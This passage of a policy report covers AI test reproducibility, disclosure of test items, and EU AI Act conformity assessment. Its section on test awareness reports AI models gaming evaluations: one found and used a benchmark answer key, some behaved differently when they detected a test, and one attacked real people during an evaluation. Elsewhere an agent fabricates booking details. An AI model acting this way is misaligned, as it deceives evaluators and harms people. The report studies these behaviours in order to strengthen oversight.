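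Grading varied less than in the earlier exercise, where Seah and colleagues found that one grading model disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. When Baek and colleagues had people check a tenth of the runs, the grader agreed with them on 99% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 96% for South Korea's. The figures are not directly comparable, since agreement on a whole task is harder to reach than agreement on one criterion. Still, much of the improvement probably came from better criteria. The institutes preferred to ask factual questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information".

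### What a standard has to fix

Before another laboratory can rerun a test, the test method has to fix a good deal more than the questions:

| What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The version of the system, including its system prompt, tools and settings | Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam* with low reasoning effort and 68% at the maximum. |
| The test items, or the rule for drawing them | In one family of four supposedly equivalent prompts, 15 of 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. |
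| The environment, including any simulated user | In one of the institutes' runs, the simulated user invented a confirmation number for a flight that the agent had been unable to verify. |
| The grader, its instructions and the reference answers | A grader credited an agent with protecting sensitive data in files that the agent had never opened. A human annotator marked the criterion as not applicable. |
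| The number of runs, and how to count refusals and unfinished runs | Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67% instead of 63% if Kelly and colleagues had counted refusals and other missing answers as correct. |
| The calculation and the decision rule | A score of 915 out of 1,000 can pass or fail. |

Specifying the version tested helps only if that version is still available when the second laboratory needs it to repeat the test. A certification scheme could require the provider to keep the certified version available to assessors while the certificate is valid.

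MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, is a useful practical example. MLCommons, the non-profit engineering consortium that develops MLPerf, reports that ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons is also helping to draft 42119-8.

MLPerf has a "closed" division, in which every company must use an equivalent model, train it on the same data and reach the same quality target, so that differences in speed reflect the hardware and software. An "open" division allows more freedom, but its results are harder to compare. Because training times vary from run to run, companies have to train each model several times, and the official result is the average after dropping the fastest and slowest runs. The rules restrict where random seeds can come from, which stops companies from searching for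 seeds that give faster runs. Companies submit their code, logs and a description of the system, and other participants can examine these and raise objections before publication.

Certification schemes could copy most of MLPerf's approach, particularly the division between comparable and flexible results. Peer review would be harder to copy, because MLPerf's participants are competitors with the skill and motive to find each other's mistakes, whereas a provider seeking a certificate may deal with a single laboratory that it pays. Speed is also easier to define than safety. Engineers can agree more easily on when a training run has finished than on whether an assistant revealed too much about a customer.

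### Reproducible tests of the wrong thing

A test result can be reproducible but irrelevant. This is the problem of measurement validity, and better statistics do not solve it. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, a technical report whose final draft went to a vote that closed in February 2026, gives the example of software that recognises objects for driverless cars. Testers often average its precision over all types of object. Street signs are more common than pedestrians at risk, and missing a sign is less serious, so a good average, even a reproducible one, can exaggerate how suitable the software is for driving.

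Pursuing reproducibility can make a test less valid, because the easiest way to get stable results is to remove the variation that users will encounter. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulator's perfectly regular clock and idealised gripper would help make its results repeatable, but they also hid the fault. Singh and colleagues argue that a claim about real use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. On that view, the robot's maker needs to test the gripper and the timing, and a thousand more simulated runs would not help.

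Artificial test conditions can also change how a system behaves. When a booking website failed to open in one of the institutes' tests, an agent wrote that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up the reservation details and prepared to add the flights to the user's calendar. If many agents reacted this way, laboratories could get closely matching results for behaviour that customers would never see.

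Reproducibility is necessary, but it is not enough. If two laboratories get 60% and 90% for the same system and cannot explain the gap, a buyer has no reason to rely on either figure, however relevant the questions were. But committees are more likely to neglect validity than reproducibility, because precision is easier to check. A laboratory can estimate precision by repeating a test, but it needs an accepted reference value to check trueness, and nobody has one for "treats applicants fairly".

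A committee should therefore choose the property and the conditions of use before working on reproducibility. Where real use brings variation, as with the timing of the robot's movements, the test should include it, and laboratories should use larger samples to offset the extra spread. Such a test costs more than a simplified simulation, and its scores will have wider intervals for the same number of runs.

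## What must be disclosed and what must stay secret

A laboratory that wants to repeat a test needs almost everything the first laboratory recorded, while a buyer needs only a few pages. Some parts of the record, such as the exact test questions, may lose their value once outsiders can read them. A certification scheme therefore has to specify who can see each part of the record.

### Three audiences

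The public includes buyers and people on the receiving end of a system, such as job applicants. They mostly want to know whether a result applies to their own case. An assessor has to check the work before deciding on a certificate. A regulator may open the file years later, after an accident, to find out what the provider knew. One reasonable way to divide the record is this:

| | Public | Assessor | Regulator |
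|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The property tested, the pass mark and the date the provider fixed it | The full plan, before any results exist | The full plan and the reasons for the pass mark |
| Data provenance | Where and when the data came from, and which groups it covers | The test items and the records of how testers collected them | The same, plus the legal basis for using personal data |
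| Configuration | The version, and any settings customers can change | Everything needed for a rerun | Proof that the version on sale is the one tested |
| Deviations from the plan | Those that could change the verdict | All, with reasons | All, with reasons |
| Results | Totals, and figures for each group affected | Every output and grade | Every output and grade, on request |
| Uncertainty | The interval and the decision rule | The calculation | The calculation |
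| Limits | Uses and groups the tests did not cover | Known faults, including those an attacker could exploit | The same, plus faults found after release |

A dated test plan guards against selective reporting. A provider could test its CV software on three samples and publish only the best result, but an assessor who received the plan in advance would ask about the other two. Readers also need to know about deviations from the plan. If one of the five employers withdrew halfway and the laboratory made up the shortfall from the other four, the result might still be sound, but the change should be reported. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires laboratories to report deviations from the test method.

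Annex IV of the AI Act covers much of what the assessor and regulator need. It lists what providers of high-risk systems must put in their technical documentation before they sell the system:

- the system's version and intended purpose
- the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics
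- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- limits on performance, including accuracy for particular groups of people.

The provider keeps this file for ten years and shows it on request to national authorities, which must protect any trade secrets in it. Annex IV does not mention uncertainty or deviations from a plan, so the CV company could record that its software found 93% of qualified applicants without adding that the 95% interval runs from 90.5% to 95.5%.

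The public gets much less information. For most high-risk systems, the provider must register the system in a public EU database, giving its intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and its instructions for use. The instructions must state the level of accuracy the provider tested, so the public should see an accuracy figure, but the test reports stay in the file.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, provides a common vocabulary for documents like these. It sorts information about an AI system into elements at four levels (the context of use, the system, the model and the dataset) and explains which elements matter to which stakeholders. It is a taxonomy, so a legislator or scheme owner still has to decide which elements to require.

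### NIST's templates for the public

NIST has drafted templates for public documents on models and datasets. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, expect these to be less complete than what a developer gives regulators or keeps for itself. They mark each field as required, recommended or optional. The default profile for models treats test information as follows:

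| Information about the model | Status |
|---|---|
| Enough detail to identify the model | Required |
| Evaluation methods, datasets and results | Recommended |
| Limits found in testing | Recommended if users might not notice them |
| Evaluation by third parties | Optional |
| Stability, reproducibility and confidence intervals | Optional |

A developer could therefore publish a conformant document that contains no test results. The profile for datasets is stricter. If a dataset has at least one defined use, the provider must explain how it checked the dataset's quality. The draft allows certification schemes to make recommended fields compulsory, so a scheme could require developers to include test results.

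Under the draft, even when test data is secret, the document should describe the characteristics that readers are likely to need, "to the extent consistent with the model provider's objectives". That qualification lets the provider decide how much to disclose. A scheme could instead require a few facts that don't reveal the test questions, such as how many items there are, who wrote them and who has seen them.

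Amironesei and Dunietz limit the templates to datasets and models because they consider documentation of whole AI systems less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that a US advocacy group objected to this choice, which NIST had already made in an earlier outline. The group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and it pointed to several existing frameworks for documenting systems. The two banking assistants support the group's argument. They share a model, so they would share a model document, and a reader would not learn from it that one of them can send money.

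Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST describes the next revision as possibly the final one.

### Whether to publish the test items

The case for publishing the questions in a test runs roughly as follows:

1. A score is only as good as the questions and reference answers behind it.
2. Some questions and answers are wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant to the intended purpose.
3. Outsiders can find these faults only if they can read the items.
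4. The test's owner and the providers who did well have little reason to look for them.
5. The owner should therefore publish the items.

The second premise is well supported. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular exam for language models, which they could do only because the questions were public. They estimated that about 6.5% of the whole set contained errors, and they found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked.

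The main objection to publishing test questions is that it changes what the test measures. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, so published questions can end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. A model may then repeat an answer it has memorised. Developers can also tune a model until it does well on the published questions without improving much on similar ones.

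In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by writing about 1,200 new problems that matched the style and difficulty of a public set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but many leading models showed little or no drop. Contamination can therefore be serious without affecting every model, and a single public score is not enough to tell which ones it has affected.

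Keeping test items out of the training data isn't always enough. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The model inferred from the form of the questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it, so its score partly measured its skill at finding answer keys.

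The objection refutes the conclusion only if all the test items must be published immediately. The third premise requires that somebody independent can read them, so a few reviewers could read them now and everyone else later. Exam boards do something similar when they publish papers after the exam.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, divides its prompts into a practice set and a hidden set. The first full version, released in December 2024, had about 12,000 English prompts in each set, covering 12 types of hazard. Developers can use the practice prompts to find and fix problems, and MLCommons published a sample of 1,200 of them online. The hidden prompts determine the official grade.

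Comparing a chatbot's results on the practice and hidden prompts can also help show whether its developer tuned it to the practice set. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 3% of the hidden ones. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, that difference is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer may have tuned the chatbot to the practice set, or the hidden prompts may simply be harder. If other chatbots show no such gap, tuning is the more likely cause.

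Keeping test items secret limits outside scrutiny. Nobody outside the organisation can find the bad questions, so an error rate like the one Gema and colleagues found could persist for years. A provider that fails can't argue that a particular prompt was unfair, and a critic who thinks the prompts neglect some danger has to judge from a sample. Readers must therefore trust the custodian's competence as well as its honesty.

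Test prompts are also hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs on its provider's computers, a laboratory has to send the prompts to the provider, which could save them. A contract can forbid this, but the laboratory may struggle to detect a breach.

For certification, a mix of disclosure and secrecy seems best. The scheme owner would publish a representative sample of test items and the rule for writing them, let independent reviewers read the hidden set under a confidentiality agreement, and replace that set regularly. It would then publish the retired items along with the errors people find in them.

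### The Volkswagen emissions case

Secret questions don't help if a product can detect that it is being tested. The best-known example comes from car emissions testing. For years, laboratories ran cars on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen struggled to make diesel engines that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, and still performed as well as the company wanted. So its engineers wrote software that recognised the test.

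According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued on 18 September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers, along with the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If the readings matched the official test procedure, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" that made them less effective, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

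Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. The team put portable instruments in the boot and drove through cities, over hills and along motorways. The team reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments.

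The researchers had not found the cause of the gap. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were responsible, and it recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator retested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators declined to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

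The European Commission had begun work on an on-road test in 2011, and the scandal added urgency. New types of car have had to pass one since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. The trip must last 90 to 120 minutes and be split about equally between urban, rural and motorway driving, but the rules do not fix the route. The manufacturer knows what kind of test to expect but can't prepare for one exact pattern of speeds. At first, diesel cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU later tightened the on-road limit.

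Manufacturers must now also give approval authorities a confidential description of any software strategy that alters the emission controls, and the conditions that trigger it. Since September 2020, EU law has required member states to check cars already on the market. This combination is useful for AI schemes because the rule for the test is public, the test itself varies, and the regulator gets details that are kept from competitors.

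### AI systems that respond to signs of a test

AI models can also respond to signs that they are in a test, so the test setting itself can change their output. Researchers call recognizing these signs *evaluation awareness*, but Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that the problem doesn't depend on awareness in any philosophical sense.

An assessor might catch this by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but that is becoming less likely. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

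Written statements also miss much of what happens inside a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a detector for each of six open models from the difference in its internal activity when a prompt announced a real user and when it announced an evaluator. The detector distinguished real users' messages from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7 at the best point in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' answers to one benchmark gave no sign of recognising a test, and the detector poorly predicted which answers would. Because the detector may partly respond to the style of benchmark questions, an AUC of 0.7 is only moderate evidence that models internally represent being tested.

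The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one task, which the author calls very tentative.
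- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had stated that they were in a test.
- At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations with real users. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. The right objective moved them one way and a wrong one the other.

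These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The line in peralice's experiment revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which nearly states the objective. If the objective is what matters, a test report should quote everything the model was told about the task.

Anthropic's figures don't show how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts, the company's reviewers linked signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 recognized a test to a concrete choice it made. The company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, information a buyer needs more than the percentage.

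Running more tests of the same kind cannot settle the question. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential (ED) as the rate of some behaviour in tests, P_T, minus the rate in real use, P_D:

ED = P_T − P_D

In one of their examples, a model schemes against its users in 5% of test runs, and a safety claim requires a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, meaning the model schemes 20 points more often in use than in tests, the rate in use is 25% and the safety claim is false even though the model passed. A claim that the model *can* do something still holds despite such a gap, because one clear instance proves it, but a claim about how often the model does it needs evidence from conditions close to real use.

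Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Assessors should therefore not remove such runs from the results.

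A certification scheme should allow an evaluator to give no verdict when test results are unreliable, and should require the provider to disclose that outcome. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

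Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the test, and prosecutors could charge people for it. An AI model can develop the same behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers train models on web pages that describe AI tests and on large numbers of graded tasks, and a model may learn from this to distinguish testing from use. In the two models whose training stages Heidari and colleagues could follow, the internal distinction was present before the models were trained to follow instructions and became clearer afterwards.

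EU law on cars bans a "defeat device", roughly a part of the design that senses driving conditions in order to weaken the emission controls. A similar ban in an AI standard would catch a developer who deliberately programmed a special mode for tests. It would miss a system that had learned to behave differently in tests, because nobody could point to the part responsible or show what it was for. A standard that limited the difference between results in tests and in use would apply whatever the cause.

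Tests can also understate how well a product performs in use. Volkswagen's cars always looked cleaner in the laboratory than on the road, but OpenAI's models did worse in safety tests than with real users. An assessor who assumed that tests always overstate performance would adjust some results in the wrong direction.

Measuring AI systems in real use is also harder than measuring cars on the road. The West Virginia team needed only a car and some instruments. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because OpenAI holds records of how people use its models. Customers' privacy is a good reason not to give such records to every laboratory. An outside laboratory can still pose as an ordinary customer, for example by opening accounts at the bank and asking the assistant about fees. This works for common errors but is less suited to rare ones. By the rule of three, 300 conversations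 without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

A practical requirement would be to run the same tasks twice, once in the usual test format and once disguised as ordinary use, and to report both results. The audit that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose takes a similar approach and produces a narrower claim instead of a single score. Publishing the disguised tasks straight away would be unwise because later models might learn to recognise them, but this is no reason to delay publishing the results.

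### Who can read the standards

Checking a certificate also requires access to the standard it refers to. ISO, IEC and the national standards bodies sell most of their standards, typically for a hundred euros or more each, and one standard often refers to several others. A company seeking certification can afford this, but a rejected job applicant who wants to know what "conforms to the standard" means probably won't pay for it.

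In the leading European case, Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of CEN, a European standards body, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's ruling. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. The Commission therefore had to disclose them, because there was an overriding public interest in people being able to find out what the law requires of a product. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects such standards.

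Standards bodies object to free access because sales fund much of their work. In late 2024, ISO and IEC took the European Commission to the General Court over its release of standards that contain their material. Their concern is reasonable, since somebody has to fund the committees, but it is at least as good an argument for publicly funding legally important standards as it is for a paywall.

The judgment's reasoning should also apply to EN 18286, which is now a harmonised standard under the AI Act. It does not cover ISO/IEC 42001, which is not a harmonised standard, so readers may still have to buy the standard that most current AI certificates are based on. It also does not give the public access to a provider's test reports.

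## Self-assessment, certification and accreditation under current rules

Under the AI Act, a company that sells CV-screening software can assess its own product, but a company that sells emotion recognition software may need an outside assessor. In the United States, Singapore and Britain, most outside assessment of AI is voluntary. Even when an independent body assesses a system, a buyer needs to know who set the criteria and who checks that the assessor is competent.

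### Assessment routes in the AI Act

A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or biometrics. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment under existing EU safety law.

Article 43 sets the procedure for each case. The European Commission's *Article 43* shows the original text, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the paragraph on regulated products in July 2026. The routes are now roughly these:

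| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening software, or any other listed use except biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the police or immigration or asylum authorities will use the system |
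| AI in a medical device, lift or similar product | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body, sometimes the manufacturer |
| AI in a car, an aircraft or, since the Omnibus, a machine | The product's own law | Nobody under the AI Act |

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists three steps for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. After these steps, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

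None of these steps requires a new test, and the CV company mostly reviews its own documentation. In ISO/IEC terminology the result is a declaration, not a certificate, though a buyer who sees the CE mark may not realise this. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a CE mark without a number means that the provider did the assessment alone.

A notified body has much more power under Annex VII. It assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can ask for more evidence. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can inspect the training and test data where necessary and, as a last resort, the trained model. If the training data does not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. For listed uses, a certificate lasts up to four years, with periodic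 audits. But the procedure starts from documents, so a notified body that found the provider's tests convincing could issue a certificate without running the system.

A provider of a biometric system can choose between these routes only if harmonised standards or common specifications exist and it has applied them in full. Otherwise it must use a notified body. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the EU published with a restriction. By December 2026 the only harmonised standard under the Act was EN 18286, on quality management, so no provider could yet have applied harmonised standards for accuracy, human oversight or the other requirements on the system itself.

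Publishing the missing standards will let providers of biometric systems assess themselves, so it will probably reduce outside assessment. That would be reasonable if the standards contained demanding tests, but much less so if they let providers set their own pass marks.

The Commission can extend Annex VII to recruitment and the other listed uses. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies for the extra work.

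### AI inside regulated products

Hospital software that warns of sepsis would typically count as a medical device and be assessed by a notified body under medical device law. The same assessment would cover the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus made this route stricter by adding the provider's quality management system and continuing surveillance to the assessment.

Some product laws let a manufacturer forgo outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps this option, but the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The manufacturer does not have to hire an assessor just because the product contains AI.

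In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body DAkkS but wrote in a personal capacity, argue that this reliance on older laws produces a risk classification that neglects the risks specific to AI. For example, manufacturers can assess most medical devices in the lowest risk class themselves, so AI in such a device is not high-risk by this route, however unreliable it is. They also doubt whether some of the procedures are suitable for assessing AI.

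The objection predates the Omnibus, which removed one odd result. A product that needs outside assessment only because of, for example, radio interference no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk. The general link between the old product laws and the AI Act's classification remains, and most of the objection still applies.

The Omnibus moved the AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act's assessment procedure. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards.

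### Presumption of conformity and common specifications

A provider may show that it complies with the AI Act in any way it likes, but following a harmonised standard makes this much easier because it creates a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its guidance that public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. The presumption covers only the legal duties that the standard addresses. If the CV company follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that its quality management system is adequate, but the company still has to show that the software is accurate.

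A standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, not when CEN and CENELEC publish it. Commission officials attend the drafting meetings as counsellors but do not write the text. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard against the Act and decides whether to cite it. For EN 18286, this took about three months from the standard's adoption, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 12 July 2026.

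Outsiders can see little of how committees write AI standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to address this. The Commission's reply, in a European Ombudsman document, describes manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". This overstates the Commission's own guidance, which lets an authority rebut the presumption of compliance. Either way, a private committee's choices have legal effect, so the public has good reason to know who made them.

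Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards bodies decline its request, miss the deadline, ignore part of the request or give too little protection to fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard has been cited or is about to be. Following common specifications also brings a presumption of conformity. They are more binding than a standard because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the EU later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission withdraws the overlapping specifications.

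Common specifications avoid the slow search for consensus but lose some of the expertise that committees bring. They too have been delayed, and the Omnibus lists this delay among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

### The position in December 2026

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard under the Act and describes the rest as still in development. These include iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity. Both catalogue copies are dated July 2026, and the prefix "prEN" marks a draft for enquiry.

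EN 18286 took about a year to go from an October 2025 draft to citation. At the same pace, the July 2026 drafts would gain legal effect in about July 2027. That would leave providers less than five months before the first high-risk rules apply. A draft that needed a second round of comments might not be ready by then.

The Omnibus moved that date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date needs no assessment unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies with weak products therefore have a reason to release them before the deadline.

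The Omnibus also changed who can assess:

- Notified bodies for medical devices and other regulated products can assess the AI in those products if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can make a single application, where the product law provides for this.
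- The AI Office, part of the Commission, became responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms.
- Notified bodies must accept a simplified form of technical documentation from smaller companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this now includes a category of "small mid-cap" firms with fewer than 750 employees.

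The Commission must give the testing to notified bodies, so the AI Office does not have to do it itself. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and it can dismiss them if they do the job badly. The provider pays the notified body directly but apparently does not choose it, whereas under the ordinary Annex VII procedure the provider can choose any notified body. This arrangement will mostly apply to biometric systems, because the other listed uses do not need outside assessment.

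A national notifying authority designates and monitors notified bodies, and it can leave the technical evaluation to the country's accreditation body. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, EU law gives each country a single accreditation body, which acts as a public authority and does not seek profit. The Commission and other member states can object to a designation.

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited the company to assess remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition systems. DEKRA describes itself as the first body accredited for such systems under the Act. Accreditation shows competence, but a member state must also designate a company before the company can issue certificates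 as a notified body.

Designation covers only certain types of system. The Omnibus added a list of codes for a system's use and its technology. For example, a notified body would need two codes to assess software that recognises emotions from a webcam, one for emotion recognition (AIB 0203) and one for machine learning on images and video (AIH 0204). A separate code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. The codes make it harder for a body with experience of simple statistical models to certify systems it does not understand, but they do not measure how well the body tests.

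### Self-certification of an emotion recognition system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to take a system of this kind through a complete assessment. The system came from RIOT, an art installation that uses a webcam to change a film according to the visitor's apparent facial emotions. The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt it as closely as they could, looked for faults, made an improved version and assessed that version.

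The researchers took their criteria from the AI Assessment Catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a long questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthy AI. An assessor gathers evidence for each item and then argues that the system meets the requirement. The researchers covered only reliability and fairness because they lacked time for the other aspects with the same medium level of risk.

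The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with an accuracy of 54%, against 25% for random guessing among four equally common emotions. Technical tests revealed a problem that the accuracy figure had hidden. The model gave its predictions an average confidence of only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its bets, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is

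ln 4 ≈ 1.386

The model therefore rated all four emotions as almost equally likely, even though its top choice was right about half the time. The training images also had no information on age, sex or race, which made it impossible to test for fairness.

The researchers enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to over 300,000, added a third set of photographs and simulated poor lighting, headscarves and other conditions. They used software to label the apparent age, sex and race of the people in the pictures. The results for the new model were as follows:

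| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68%, against a minimum of 60% |
| Average confidence | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and Black people | 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | 46% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 55% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. The exercise led them to find and fix real faults, and they published the code so others could check the work. But the results are weaker evidence for a certificate than the conclusion suggests.

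They counted the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. But the new model was poorly calibrated, with average confidence about 11 points above its accuracy. The old model was underconfident, and the new one is probably overconfident. The accuracy figures are also not strictly comparable, because the two versions were tested on different sets of images.

The fairness verdict is harder to defend. Accuracy was more than 20 points lower for people over 70 than for younger groups, yet the assessment rated the gaps acceptable in every category tested. The researchers said they could not find more pictures of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that other uses would require a fix before certification. An independent assessor might also have accepted the gaps for an art installation, but would probably have written the exclusion into the certificate.

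The assessment also fell well short of establishing legal conformity. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so meeting it creates no presumption of conformity. The researchers did not assess a quality management system, prepare the full technical documentation or set up post-release monitoring. They point out that a provider would also have to check that the system's use was legal, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons.

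Article 43 raises a more basic obstacle. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, and there were no harmonised standards for the Act's requirements on the system, so a provider in this position would have needed a notified body and could not have used internal control, however thorough its self-assessment. "Self-certification" is also a contradiction in ISO/IEC terminology, because certification requires a third party.

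### General-purpose models and other countries

Other regimes divide the work differently:

| Regime | Who assesses | Who sets the criteria | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The provider, plus outside evaluators it appoints | The code sets the process, and the provider decides how much risk is acceptable | The AI Office supervises the provider, but evaluators need no accreditation |
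| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 | Not yet clear |
| California's Senate Bill 813, as proposed in 2025 | Private bodies that the state designates | Each private body, in a plan it submits to the state | The state's attorney general |
| Singapore's AI Verify and assurance pilot | The company itself, or a testing firm | A government-backed framework, with details left to the participants | No compulsory accreditation |
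| Britain's assurance market | Private assurance firms | Usually the client, or a standard it chooses | The UK Accreditation Service for some services |

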